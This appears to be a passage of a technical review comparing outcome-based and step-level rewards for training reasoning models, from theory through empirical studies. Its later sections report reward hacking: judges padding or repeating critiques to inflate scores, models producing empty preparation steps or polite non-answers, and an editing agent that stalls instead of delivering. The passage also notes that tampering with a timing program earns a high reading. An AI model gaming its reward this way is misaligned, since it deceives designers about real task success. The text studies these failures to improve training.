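Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, measured the cost of having only totals more exactly. They let each step's reward lie between 0 and 1, so the return lies between 0 and $H$. With constant step coverage, about $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories are enough to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best return, and in the worst case the learner needs that many, up to logarithmic factors. For step rewards they cite a 2021 lower bound of $H^3/\varepsilon^2$, which makes the price of a single label one factor of $H$. (Jia and colleagues scale returns differently, so the powers of $H$ in the two papers are not directly comparable.)

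Fixing the shortfall as a share of the maximum return is often more natural. If $\varepsilon$ is 5% of $H$, the two expressions become $H^2/0.05^2$ and $H/0.05^2$. Doubling the task's length then quadruples the data needed with totals and doubles the lower bound with step rewards.

The worst case behind this result is a chain of steps with two actions at each, one slightly better than the other. The environment is completely predictable, so all the difficulty comes from the labels, which are all or nothing. With twenty steps, an episode whose true return is 12 gets a label of 20 with probability 0.6 and a label of 0 otherwise. The average is correct, but the standard deviation is about 10, much larger than the effect of any one action. If each step instead added its own independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the total would have a standard deviation of only 2.2 and about a twentieth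 of the variance.

With this milder noise, the disadvantage can disappear. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, divided each episode into $m$ equal segments and gave the agent one noisy sum per segment. They measured regret, the total reward an agent loses over $K$ episodes compared with the best policy. When the agent knows how the environment responds to actions, the worst-case regret grows like $d\sqrt{HK}$, where $d$ is the number of features that determine the reward. The number of segments affects only logarithmic terms. More segments give the agent more labels, but each label covers fewer steps, and these two effects cancel when the agent estimates the value of a whole episode.

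So I would not assume that outcome supervision always requires an extra factor of $H$ in data. A test suite that reports how many tests passed is closer to the sums that Liu and colleagues studied, while a reviewer who accepts or rejects the whole submission is closer to Ren and Xie's worst case.

### Thumbs up or thumbs down

Yes-or-no labels also make mistakes harder to detect if episodes are long enough to make one answer almost certain. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) models a supervisor who gives a segment a thumbs up with probability $1/(1+e^{-x})$, where $x$ is the segment's total reward. Suppose a good step is worth 0.5 and a bad one 0. Twenty good steps add up to 10 and get a thumbs up with probability 0.99995. If one of the twenty is bad, the probability is still 0.99993, so the mistake almost never changes the label. In a segment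 of two steps, the same mistake lowers the probability from 0.73 to 0.62.

Du and colleagues proved that the regret contains a factor of about $\exp(Hr_{\max}/2m)$, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward a step can have, and that no algorithm can avoid the exponential growth. Liu and colleagues extended this from small sets of states to large ones, with a lower bound proportional to $\exp(Hr_{\max}/2m)\sqrt{m}$. With $H = 20$ steps and $r_{\max} = 0.5$, this expression is 148 for one label per episode and about 5 for ten. Liu and colleagues also let the algorithm choose where to cut each episode, but equal segments gave the best guarantee.

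Comparisons between two complete episodes have a similar weakness. Ren and Xie's guarantee for comparisons has the same leading dependence on $H$ as the one for totals, but it is multiplied by a constant that depends on how strongly the difference in return determines the result of the comparison. That constant can grow exponentially with the range of returns, which Jia and colleagues describe as a basic feature of the standard model of such comparisons.

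### When every step has to succeed

All these results assume that the quantity to maximise is a sum. Ren and Xie also consider outcomes that are products,

$$R(h_H) = r_1 \times r_2 \times \dots \times r_H,$$

where $h_H$ is the complete history and each $r_i$ is 1 if step $i$ succeeds and 0 if it fails. The outcome is 1 only when every step succeeds. In their example there are two actions at each step, one of them correct, and the data come from a policy that picks at random. The setting works like a combination lock. Nine correct choices out of ten give a 0, and so do ten wrong ones. A sum would be 9 in the first case and 0 in the second, but the product hides both how many steps failed and which ones.

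A random episode opens the lock with probability $2^{-H}$, so the learner may need on the order of $2^H$ trajectories, which is 1,024 for ten steps and about $10^{15}$ for fifty. (The precise inequality gives a quarter of these numbers for an expected shortfall below 1/8.) With step labels, a single trajectory would be enough, because a 0 at any step means the other action is correct.

The step coverage here is only 2, the same as in the example with a sum, so good coverage of individual steps is not enough. A designer can always turn the product into a sum by giving the whole reward at the last step and including all earlier actions in the state. But the data must then cover complete histories, for which the coverage is $2^H$.

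Ren and Xie measure how much an outcome rule hides by comparing two candidate reward functions $r$ and $r'$:

$$\kappa = \sup_{r\neq r'}\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{H}\mathbb E_\mu\big[(r_i-r_i')^2\big]}{\mathbb E_\mu\big[(R-R')^2\big]}.$$

The numerator measures how much the two functions differ on steps, and the denominator measures how much they differ on outcomes. Two ten-step locks with opposite combinations differ at every step, so the numerator is 10. Their outcomes differ on only 2 of the 1,024 possible episodes, so the denominator is 2/1,024 and the ratio is 5,120. If the outcome were the sum, the ratio for these two locks would be 1. Ren and Xie prove that a polynomial amount of data is enough when $\kappa$ and a second coefficient, which measures information lost while computing values, stay moderate and the outcome rule meets some further conditions.

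The exponential result is a worst case that assumes random data, and better data help a great deal. For example, a policy that gets each step right 90% of the time completes ten steps in 35% of attempts and fifty steps in about one attempt in 194. Mistakes in real reasoning are also less final than in the lock, because a model can notice and repair them. The lock is a better comparison for a long proof in which every line must hold than for a calculation the model can check and redo.

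### Agents that gather their own data

An agent that learns online chooses which episodes to collect, so it also has to find the useful ones. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that needs about $C_{\text{cov}}H^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes when returns lie between 0 and 1, multiplied by a factor for the complexity of the candidate functions. The coverability $C_{\text{cov}}$ is the coverage the best possible dataset would provide for all the policies under consideration. This bound is within a factor of about $H$ of the bound for a comparable algorithm that sees step rewards.

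The algorithm chooses its reward and value estimates together, favouring those that fit the totals observed so far and predict a high return. In each round, it runs trajectories that follow the resulting policy for one step, two steps, and so on up to $H$, then follow a fixed reference policy for the remaining steps. Choosing the reward function first and exploring afterwards can fail, because a wrong reward model may keep the agent away from the data that would correct the model. In the worst case, no amount of data is enough.

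Even when the final verdict is the sum of the step rewards, it can give too little information to a learner that relies on the reward having a simple form. Chen and colleagues constructed two-step problems whose reward depends on $d$ features. With step rewards, about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes are enough. With only the total, any algorithm needs a number of episodes that grows exponentially with $d$. The two results are compatible because coverability must be exponentially large in these problems. An algorithm that sees step rewards can exploit the form of the reward to learn despite poor coverability, which may be impossible when it sees only the total.

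### Honest labels

Jia and colleagues suggest that any gap between outcome and process supervision in practice probably comes from the algorithms, since the data contain enough information. That is plausible when the final score is the sum of the step rewards and the data have good coverage. But the theorems apply to learners that search over whole classes of reward and value functions, which can be computationally infeasible. They don't show that GRPO, which gives every token equal credit, uses total scores nearly as well. The theorems also measure data in episodes rather than hours of human work, so they don't establish whether labeling twenty steps is worth the extra effort.

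The most important assumption is that labels are unbiased. A label can be noisy, but its average must equal the true return for every trajectory, including those the agent chose in order to affect the label. In the website example, tampering gets a reading of 15 but has a true value of 0. A learner that fits step rewards to such readings will assign a high reward to editing the timing program, and more data will make that estimate more precise without correcting it.

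The step labels in these comparisons are also idealised, because they are the true step rewards and add up to the average final label. The supervisor's scores in the website example are only predictions, so they may be wrong and may not add up to that average. Whether they are a better guide than the final reading depends on the errors the supervisor and the timing program make, which a count of trajectories doesn't measure.

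## Step labels against final-answer labels in training models to reason

The sample-size bounds compared final verdicts with true step rewards, but nobody has the true rewards when a language model works through a maths problem. Researchers instead use labels for the final answer or for each step, and often train a reward model to predict those labels.

### What the two reward models predict

An outcome reward model learns from final answers. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, trained one by giving every step of a solution the same label: correct if the solution ended in the right answer, incorrect otherwise. After step $i$, the model therefore estimates

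$$\Pr(\text{final answer correct} \mid h_i),$$

which is the value $V^\mu(h_i)$ under the policy $\mu$ that wrote the training solutions. A process reward model learns from labels on the steps themselves, and estimates

$$\Pr(\text{steps } 1,\dots,i \text{ all correct} \mid h_i).$$

If a solution contains an arithmetic error that the policy usually corrects later, the first probability might be 0.8 while the second is close to 0. If the steps so far are all correct but the method is unlikely to lead to the answer, the first is low and the second is high.

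*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) gave each finished solution a single score. The outcome model's score was its prediction at the last token, and the process model's score was the product of the probabilities that each step was correct. The product slightly favours short solutions, since ten steps at 0.98 each give 0.82 and twenty give 0.67.

Reward models can be used for selection or for training. In selection, a fixed model writes many solutions and the reward model picks one, so the reward model's mistakes matter only if it overrates one of those solutions. In training, the scores change the model that writes the solutions, so whatever the reward model overrates becomes more common.

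In Lightman and colleagues' paper, the step labels trained only the model that graded solutions. The researchers deliberately did not use reinforcement learning to train the model that wrote the solutions. OpenAI's announcement of the results mixed up the two kinds of training when it said that OpenAI had trained a model by rewarding each correct step of reasoning.

### The 2022 comparison

Uesato and colleagues did train the model that wrote the solutions. They used a 70-billion-parameter language model and a set of grade-school word problems, and measured two kinds of error. Final-answer error is the share of problems with a wrong answer. Reasoning error, which they call trace error, is the share of correctly answered problems whose solutions human annotators judged to contain a wrong step.

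The most process-based method trained the model to imitate complete human solutions. The most outcome-based method started with a model prompted with five worked examples, then repeatedly generated solutions and trained the model on those that reached the right answer. At test time, every model generated 96 solutions per problem, and a majority vote or a reward model selected one.

| Training | Selection | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
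|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Right final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | Outcome model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Process model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Right final answers | Outcome model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Outcome model's scores | Outcome model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Imitation, then outcome model's scores | Outcome model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
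| Imitation, then process model's scores | Process model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Models trained with final-answer supervision got nearly the same share of answers right as models trained by imitation, using one to four tokens of supervision per question instead of hundreds. But their solutions that reached the right answer contained many more bad steps. The annotators checked only 200 problems per model and often disagreed, so small differences in reasoning error mean little.

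Training on the outcome model's scores instead of a direct check of the final answer cut reasoning error from 12.4% to 5.5%. Although the outcome model had learned only from final-answer labels, its predictions agreed with those labels just 77% of the time, and with human step labels 85% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising sound steps is easier for the model than working out the answer internally. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step seldom leads to a right answer.

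The last two rows of the table compare outcome and process scores as training rewards, and the results are practically tied. When the models gave a single answer without any selection, the outcome version had the lower error, 31.2% against 34.4%. This is a weak test of step labels. The process model had only 1,560 labelled solutions and started from the outcome model's parameters. The two versions also optimised over different horizons. The process version treated each step as its own episode, writing 96 candidates for the next step and keeping the highest-scoring one, while the outcome version chose among complete solutions.

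### The 2023 comparison

Lightman and colleagues collected far more human labels, about 800,000 on 75,000 solutions to harder competition-style problems. They trained their large reward models from GPT-4. The process model picked a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of 500 test problems when choosing among 1,860 solutions per problem. It beat both the outcome model and majority voting, and its lead grew with the number of solutions.

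They also tested the methods on 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions to choose from for each question. The process model chose a correct answer for 72.9% of the questions, the outcome model for 63.8% and majority voting for 61.3%.

These large models were trained on different data. The outcome model's training set was about ten times larger and came from random samples. For the process model, the researchers mostly chose wrong solutions that earlier versions of it had rated highly.

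A second experiment removed the difference. The researchers treated the large process model as the labeller and trained small reward models on identical solutions with three kinds of label:

- the position of the first wrong step
- a single verdict on whether every step was correct
- a check of the final answer

Labels marking the first wrong step worked best at every amount of data, labels marking only whether a solution contained an error came second, and labels based on the final answer worked worst. The gap between the first two measures how much it helps to know where the error is. The gap between the last two comes largely from solutions that reach the right answer by wrong reasoning, which an answer check accepts.

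Human labellers also stopped at the first wrong step. For a correct solution, step labels therefore give the same information as an accurate judgement of the whole solution. Their advantage comes entirely from locating the first error in incorrect solutions.

Lightman and colleagues think their result differs so much from the 2022 one because of the amount of supervision, since in their own data a little process supervision performed about as well as a lot of outcome supervision. That is plausible, but the part of the 2022 study most like theirs is its comparison of reward models for selecting solutions, where the process model had a slightly lower error rate (14.1% against 14.8%). Neither paper shows what effect 800,000 human step labels would have as a training reward.

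### Where step labels come from

Human step labels are expensive, and they also contain some information about the outcome. Lightman and colleagues showed their labellers the correct final answer, and Uesato and colleagues showed theirs a full reference solution. A labeller who knows that the answer is 14 can more easily spot the step that leads to a different answer. But a labeller can also reject a bad step in a solution that ends in 14, which checking only the final answer would miss.

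The cheapest substitute is to label each prefix with its success rate over fresh rollouts, as *VinePPO* does during training. Math-Shepherd, a widely used process reward model, learned from labels of this kind. If seven of eight continuations reach the right answer, the prefix gets a high label, even if its last line is wrong and the model corrected the error in all seven. A correct but difficult line gets a low label if only one continuation in eight succeeds. These labels estimate $V^\mu$, the same quantity that an outcome reward model estimates. They attach hindsight feedback to a step, and all their information comes from final answers.

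A step reward can also be implicit in a model trained on outcomes. One method writes the score of a complete answer as

$$\beta \sum_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_{t-1})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid h_{t-1})},$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference model and $\beta$ sets the scale. The designer fits the whole sum to final-answer labels and then uses each token's term as its reward. No one has labelled a single step, so the terms can only spread the outcome information over the tokens.

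The bonus that Tsao and colleagues give robots for steps that resemble past successes also comes from outcomes alone. It equals

$$\lambda\,\operatorname{clip}_\beta\!\left(\log\frac{w^+(s,a)}{w^-(s,a)}\right),$$

where $w^+$ is the share of successful episodes that took action $a$ in state $s$ at that step, and $w^-$ is the same share for failed ones. The weight $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus, and here $\beta$ is the limit at which the method cuts off extreme values. Suppose a fifth of all episodes succeed, and a certain step occurs in 30% of successes and 10% of failures. The logarithm of 3 is 1.1, so the step earns $1.1\lambda$. By Bayes' rule, the same 3 is the odds of success after that step (0.75) divided by the overall odds (0.25). The bonus is therefore another estimate of how promising the step is, in different units.

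For agents that search the web or use tools, outcomes may be the only practical source of labels. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that in such tasks it is often unclear whether a single action is correct, so this has to be estimated from the eventual outcome.

Model judges avoid this by reading a step and judging it. How much outcome information they use depends on what they see, and their reliability depends on the type of step. *PRO-Step* (2026) trained a process reward model for systems that search documents before answering, using labels from the language model QwQ-32B. The researchers checked 50 labelled trajectories by hand and agreed with 84% of the step labels. A stronger model also audited the labels, and its agreement with them, measured by $\kappa$ (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.82 for answers, 0.52 for searches and only 0.12 for reasoning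 steps. The judge was thus most reliable on the final answer, where a step label adds least. The 0.12 is a rough figure because reasoning steps made up just a tenth of the audit.

Labels from formal proof checkers come closest to having no outcome information. *LeanPRM* (2026) translates each step of a proof into the programming language Lean, and marks a step as wrong if Lean rejects the translation. The translation can introduce its own errors. One solution correctly used the fact that $x-y$ divides $x^m-y^m$, but the step got the label "incorrect" because the translation named the library theorem in a form that Lean did not accept.

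The definition of an error also varies between datasets. *LeanPRM* marks the first step that lacks a justification, while the benchmark ProcessBench counts a missing justification only if it affects the validity of the solution. As training went on, the model placed more flags before the benchmark's first error, 158 at one checkpoint and 379 at a later one. The researchers suspect that the difference in conventions caused this increase, but they have not tested this.

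### Why DeepSeek-R1 trained on final answers

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) made outcome rewards the best-known method for training models to reason. Its first model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, learned without any human solutions. A program scored each response on whether the answer was correct and whether the reasoning was between the required tags, and the GRPO algorithm trained the model on these scores, using 16 responses per question. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

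DeepSeek's researchers list three problems with process reward models. In general reasoning, steps are hard to define. It is also hard to decide whether an intermediate step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels do not scale. Finally, they write that a learned process reward model inevitably leads to reward hacking, and that retraining it takes more compute.

The first two objections are specific to step labels, but the third applies to every learned reward, so DeepSeek also rejected learned outcome models for reasoning tasks. It was choosing between a rule and a learned judge at least as much as between outcomes and steps, and the three objections do not rule out step rewards that a program can check. The paper gives no scores for its attempts with process reward models, and the researchers say that their failure does not prove the approach unworkable.

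Longer reasoning raises another difficulty, which DeepSeek does not list. During R1-Zero's training, words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent, as the model learned to reconsider its own work. Under the labelling rule of 2022, every step after the first major mistake counts as incorrect, including the one that repairs it. A process reward model trained on such labels would penalise a model for exploring a wrong idea and then abandoning it, so labelling rules for long reasoning need to account for repairs.

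Rewarding only answers left R1-Zero with reasoning that was hard to read and mixed languages. For the final R1 model, DeepSeek added a rule-based reward on the reasoning itself, set by the share of its words in the target language. In a test on a smaller model, this reward kept the language consistent but slightly lowered the coding score.

The method also depended on a capable starting model. In DeepSeek's early runs, models with 7 and 16 billion parameters did not improve meaningfully on the AIME problems, and their longer answers tended to become repetitive.

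### Step scores as a fallback

Weak models train poorly on hard problems partly because GRPO gives no learning signal when every answer in a group is wrong. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, all eight attempts in a group fail with probability $0.95^8$, or 66%. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) found in *VeriGate* that a model with 1.5 billion parameters failed every attempt on 45.6% of the problems in one training set, and still on 39.9% after a full pass of training. On a harder set, the share fell only from 82.9% to 78.2%.

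VeriGate uses step scores only on these problems. If the eight answers include both right and wrong ones, it runs ordinary GRPO on the final answers. If all eight are wrong, a process reward model scores each step. Each step's credit is the sum of the scores from that step onwards, as in GRPO with step rewards, except that VeriGate normalises the sums instead of the individual scores.

For example, take two wrong answers, one with step scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the other with 0.6 and 0.2. The sums are 1.8, 0.9 and 0.1 for the first answer and 0.8 and 0.2 for the second. After normalising, the first answer's steps get credits of +1.71, +0.23 and -1.08, and the second's get +0.07 and -0.92. The promising opening becomes more likely even though nobody has solved the problem yet. (Like other sums of step scores, this could reward padding.)

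Agrawal and colleagues report relative gains on six benchmarks that average about 20% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 12% for the 7-billion-parameter model. Mean accuracy rose from 24.8% to 27.8% for the smaller model and from 42.0% to 43.6% for the larger one. Much of the larger model's 12% comes from AIME, where its score rose from 6.67% to 10%, which is one more correct answer on a 30-question test.

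The variants they tried on the small model are more informative than the headline. Averaging their six benchmark scores gives:

| Training reward, 1.5-billion-parameter model | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Final answers only | 24.8% |
| Product of step scores, on every problem | 10.0% |
| Product of step scores, only when all answers fail | 26.7% |
| Step-by-step credit, on every problem | 21.7% |
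| Step-by-step credit, only when all answers fail (VeriGate) | 27.8% |

Replacing the answer check with step scores was harmful, and replacing it with their product was far more harmful. The model learned to write wrong solutions that the process reward model scored highly. Using the same scores only on problems where every attempt failed improved performance instead. Most of VeriGate's improvement over plain GRPO therefore comes from limiting step scores to those problems, and about one point comes from giving each step separate credit. VeriGate's advantage over the best outcome-only method, a corrected version of GRPO that reached 26.6%, is also about one point.

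At 7 billion parameters, the product of step scores did much less harm, with a mean of 40.9% against 42.0% for final answers. Both models are small by current standards and all the tasks are mathematical, so I trust the ordering of the variants more than the size of the gains.

*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), which compares process and outcome rewards in small models, also cautions that step feedback can encourage overly long or unnecessary reasoning unless something constrains the answer as a whole.

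### Right answers for wrong reasons

A final-answer reward gives a lucky guess as much credit as a proof, so training may reinforce bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. Uesato and colleagues give an example from a model trained on final answers. Asked how many face masks someone uses in two days at six a day, the model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied 6 by 2 and correctly answered 12.

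The choice between step labels and final-answer labels matters more when unsound reasoning often reaches the right answer. Suppose half of a model's solutions use a sound method that is right 90% of the time, and half use an unsound one that is right 10% of the time. If the designer keeps only solutions with right answers, 90% of them use the sound method, so final-answer labels remove most of the unsound solutions without step labels. If the questions are instead yes-or-no and the unsound method is right half the time, only 64% of the solutions kept use the sound method. Further rounds of training will keep favouring the sound method, but more slowly. If a shortcut succeeds as often as sound reasoning, a final-answer reward favours neither.

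The evidence from mathematics mostly fits the optimistic case. In the 2022 study, a prompted model trained on final answers made more reasoning errors than a model trained by imitation, 19.8% against 11.4%, but the two had different starting points. The paper does not give the prompted model's reasoning error before training, so the comparison cannot show that the outcome reward made its reasoning worse. When training on final answers started from the imitation model, reasoning error went from 11.4% to 12.1%, a change well within the noise. R1-Zero learned to check its own work even though its reward did not score checking.

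In an experiment on logical reasoning, *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) varied how much of the reward came from matching a reference line of reasoning and how much from the final answer. When the reward depended only on the final answer, the model became worse at abductive problems, which ask for the best explanation of some facts, than it had been before reinforcement learning. Giving the reasoning a weight of 0.2 was enough to recover the loss. This method needs tasks with a known reference solution, and because it rewards similarity to that solution, it would also penalise a valid alternative.

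The clearest evidence of harm comes from training models as judges. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, studied language models that compare two answers, list their reasons and choose the better answer. They broke human experts' explanations into separate points and measured the fraction that each model's reasons matched. In one case, OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both correctly chose the second of two sets of advertisements. The reasons listed by o3 included that the first set broke the length limit and left out the product's name. Those listed by o3-mini cited the second set's emoji and layout as strengths, and matched none of the experts' four points.

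Wang and colleagues then trained judges with GRPO. Rewarding only the correct choice lowered the match with human reasons from 0.25 to 0.21. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. Multiplying the reward for the choice by a score for the reasons raised the match to 0.37 and nearly eliminated one-sided praise. During training, both versions earned almost identical rewards for their choices, so a designer watching only those rewards would have seen little difference.

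The difference appeared on new tasks. On JudgeBench, a test of difficult comparisons, the larger judge scored 82.0% when trained with the combined reward and 75.7% when trained with the outcome reward alone. When each judge supplied the reward for training another model, the model trained with the combined-reward judge scored 69 on a creative writing benchmark, against 62 for the other. On hard general prompts, the gap was about two points and the error ranges overlapped.

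When there are only two answers to choose from, a judge with bad reasons will often choose correctly, since a random guess is right half the time. That may explain why outcome training did visible damage here and little in mathematics. The measure is imperfect, because a judge may have a good reason that the experts did not mention, and the reasons it writes down may not be what produced its choice.

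Wang and colleagues also tried rewarding the reasons alone. The judge then started giving verdicts that contradicted its own reasons, because the reward no longer depended on the verdict.

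## How models exploit rewards for intermediate steps

A judge who scores unfinished work can only reward steps that look like progress. If these steps are easier to produce than a finished solution, training makes them more common, and the model may finish less often. A step scored by a process reward model or a language-model judge usually keeps its reward even if the solution fails, unlike in potential-based shaping.

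The problem often appears late in training. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains that high scores go with good work early in training. Strong optimisation then pushes the model towards outputs that were rare in the judge's training data, where surface features can dominate the score. On a training curve, the step reward keeps rising while the success rate levels off or falls.

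### Repetition, padding, empty habits and early stopping

In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained language models to judge pairs of answers, rewarding them for choosing the better answer and for writing critiques that matched those of human annotators. At first they measured the match by recall, the share of the annotators' points that the model also made. Recall doesn't penalize wrong or trivial points, so the models padded their output with more and more critiques. Their training reward rose while their benchmark scores fell.

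They switched to the F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of the judge's critiques that match a human one. Late in a longer run, the judge began to repeat critiques word for word. Its responses became excessively long, and the reward for critiques rose while the reward for correct choices fell.

A judge could raise its F1 by repeating a critique. Suppose the annotator made two points and the judge writes four critiques, one of which matches. Precision is 0.25, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.33. If the judge writes the matching critique five more times and the scoring program counts every copy, precision rises to 0.67 and F1 to 0.57. The critique bonus required an F1 above 0.5, so the judge would earn it without adding a new point.

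A model can also learn to show habits the judge approves of without doing the work they normally support. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a process reward model on Lightman and colleagues' human step labels, then used its scores to train models on mathematics. One nine-step answer had three steps of preparation followed by six steps of faulty solution. When each step's credit was the sum of its own and all later scores, the preparation steps got +2.54, +1.57 and +0.82, and every solution step got negative credit. The model learned to prepare without solving anything. Training collapsed at its 25th step, and by the 80th the model's average benchmark score had fallen from 39.5 before training to around 30.

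Early stopping shows up as a drop in the number of steps. In some of Cheng and colleagues' runs, the model answered with an irrelevant "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or with nothing at all. The reward model scores each step using only the text up to that point, so a polite phrase can score well because it contains no mathematical error. The step reward rose while the share of correct answers dropped sharply.

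The credit formula can cause a similar failure. One version subtracted a baseline from every step, so answers with more steps lost more. The model learned to write a single, enormously long step. A designer who tracked only the token count would have mistaken this for padding, so it helps to plot the number of steps as well.

### An agent that kept looking and did not finish

The most detailed record of such an exploit comes from video editing. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, built 797 editing tasks from 49 films and their released trailers. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters that can read text and images, on 716 of the tasks for 50 updates. The other 81 tasks, from six different films, served as the test. There were four types of task:

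- Content Selection: choose the shots for part of a trailer
- Narrative Sequencing: put shuffled shots in order
- Rough Cut: decide where each shot starts and ends
- Fine Cut: add dialogue, music and transitions, and render the result

The agent had up to 100 turns to inspect the material, use editing tools and deliver a file. The file then got an outcome score from 0 to 1 for its quality, and a missing or invalid file got 0. A program scored the first two task types by comparing the file with the real trailer. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored Fine Cut, and the score for Rough Cut combined both methods.

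A different model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, supplied the process reward. It scored every turn three times as -1, 0 or +1 and averaged the results. A turn got +1 for new relevant information, a verified correction or an edit that clearly advanced the task, 0 for routine file operations, and -1 for observed errors or false claims of having checked something.

Eight attempts at the same task formed a group, as in GRPO. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the credit for turn $t$ of attempt $i$ was

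$$A_{i,t} = A_i^{\text{out}} + \lambda\,\frac{r_{i,t}-\mu_t}{\sigma_t}.$$

Here $A_i^{\text{out}}$ is the usual GRPO credit for the final result. The turn's process score is $r_{i,t}$, and $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores at turn $t$ across the group. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.5.

This formula does not add up process scores over an attempt, so a longer attempt does not automatically earn more, but the formula can still discourage finishing. Suppose that at turn 40, six attempts inspect another frame and score +1, while two write the final file and score 0. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.46. After normalization and weighting, inspecting gets +0.27 and finishing gets -0.81. Finishing gets more total credit only if the outcome credit is more than 1.08 higher for the finished attempts.

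With $\lambda$ fixed, the process reward rose throughout training, but the outcome reward fell after update 30. Over the last ten updates, the outcome reward averaged 0.257, compared with 0.356 in a run that used the outcome reward alone. The agent kept calling tools to gather evidence and often ran out of budget before delivering anything.

| Behaviour on test tasks | Outcome reward only | Fixed process reward | Faded process reward |
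|---|---|---|---|
| Turns per attempt | 45.1 | 82.4 | 56.9 |
| Tool calls per attempt | 52.2 | 165.8 | 99.5 |
| Images viewed per attempt | 84.2 | 143.6 | 129.8 |
| Turns with words of self-correction | 19.0% | 24.8% | 36.0% |
| Attempts that ran out of budget | 0.3% | 44.1% | 6.2% |

Looking closely at the footage and reconsidering a decision are good habits for an editor, and Zhao and colleagues think they helped early in training. But the self-correction measure only detects phrases such as "wait" or "let me re-check", not whether the agent corrected anything.

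The faded version started from the fixed run's model at update 20. It then reduced the weight according to

$$\lambda_u = 0.5\left(1-\frac{u-20}{10}\right)^3$$

until it reached zero at update 30. The weight was already down to 0.06 by update 25, and the last 20 updates used only the outcome reward.

| Training | Content Selection | Narrative Sequencing | Rough Cut | Fine Cut | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
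| None | 0.657 | 0.303 | 0.205 | 0.152 | 0.284 |
| Outcome reward only | 0.821 | 0.500 | 0.356 | 0.201 | 0.413 |
| Fixed process reward | 0.482 | ≈0.46 | 0.276 | 0.239 | 0.334 |
| Faded process reward | 0.804 | 0.552 | 0.348 | 0.293 | 0.447 |

(The approximate value follows from the other scores and the overall mean.)

On the first three task types, fading averaged 0.568, against 0.559 for the outcome reward alone. Fading did better only on Narrative Sequencing and slightly worse on the other two. Each method had only one training run, so a difference of 0.009 is no evidence that either is better. The gain on Fine Cut, from 0.201 to 0.293, is much larger.

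### Where step rewards helped

A single verdict was also least informative on Fine Cut. In the untrained model's attempts, the process judge rated 17% of Fine Cut turns as good and 36% as bad, compared with 43% to 55% good and 9% to 12% bad on the other tasks. Giving every turn equal credit is less accurate when good and bad turns are mixed. This explanation is plausible, but Zhao and colleagues did not test it separately.

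Even the fixed process reward beat outcome-only training on Fine Cut, possibly because the untrained model already used 87 turns on these tasks, which left less room for the reward to lengthen its attempts. On Narrative Sequencing, by contrast, attempts grew from 15 turns before training to 85 with the fixed reward.

But finer feedback does not always help. Zhao and colleagues also trained the model token by token to imitate a copy of itself that had received suggestions for each turn. The model's overall score fell from 0.284 to 0.044.

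Step rewards can help most when a model almost never succeeds. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) took a single AIME problem that a 7-billion-parameter model solved in 3.9% of attempts. Training on the final answer raised this to 10.2%, while training with partial credit raised it to 92.2%. A judge gave partial credit for reaching any of five key parts of the known solution, with much larger rewards for later parts.

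This reward left little room for exploitation, because there were only five milestones and the largest rewards came near the end. Few designers can list such milestones for every task. The researchers also trained and tested the model on the same problem, so the result shows that step rewards can help a model find a rare solution, but not that they improve its mathematics in general.

The same experiment shows that average reward can rise even when a model never solves the problem. Clay and colleagues first trained another copy of the model to avoid the correct answer, then gave it the same partial credit. Its average reward rose to about 0.6, but it did not solve the problem in any of 128 attempts.

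Rewarding near misses can also hinder a model once it is capable of full success. In a simpler task, the model had to produce an exact film quotation. A reward for similarity to the quotation raised one model's success rate from about 0.5% to nearly 50%, while an exact-match reward raised it to only 10%. A version that already produced the quotation in 14% of attempts did better with the exact-match reward, which raised its success rate to 98.7%. Clay and colleagues suggest that the similarity reward gave too little incentive to turn a close approximation into an exact match.

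### Sum or minimum

Cheng and colleagues' main remedy was to replace the sum of the step scores with their minimum. If $r_1,\dots,r_n$ are the scores and $w$ is the position of the lowest one, the credit for step $t$ is

$$G_t = \begin{cases}\min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & \text{if } t\le w,\\ 0 & \text{if } t>w.\end{cases}$$

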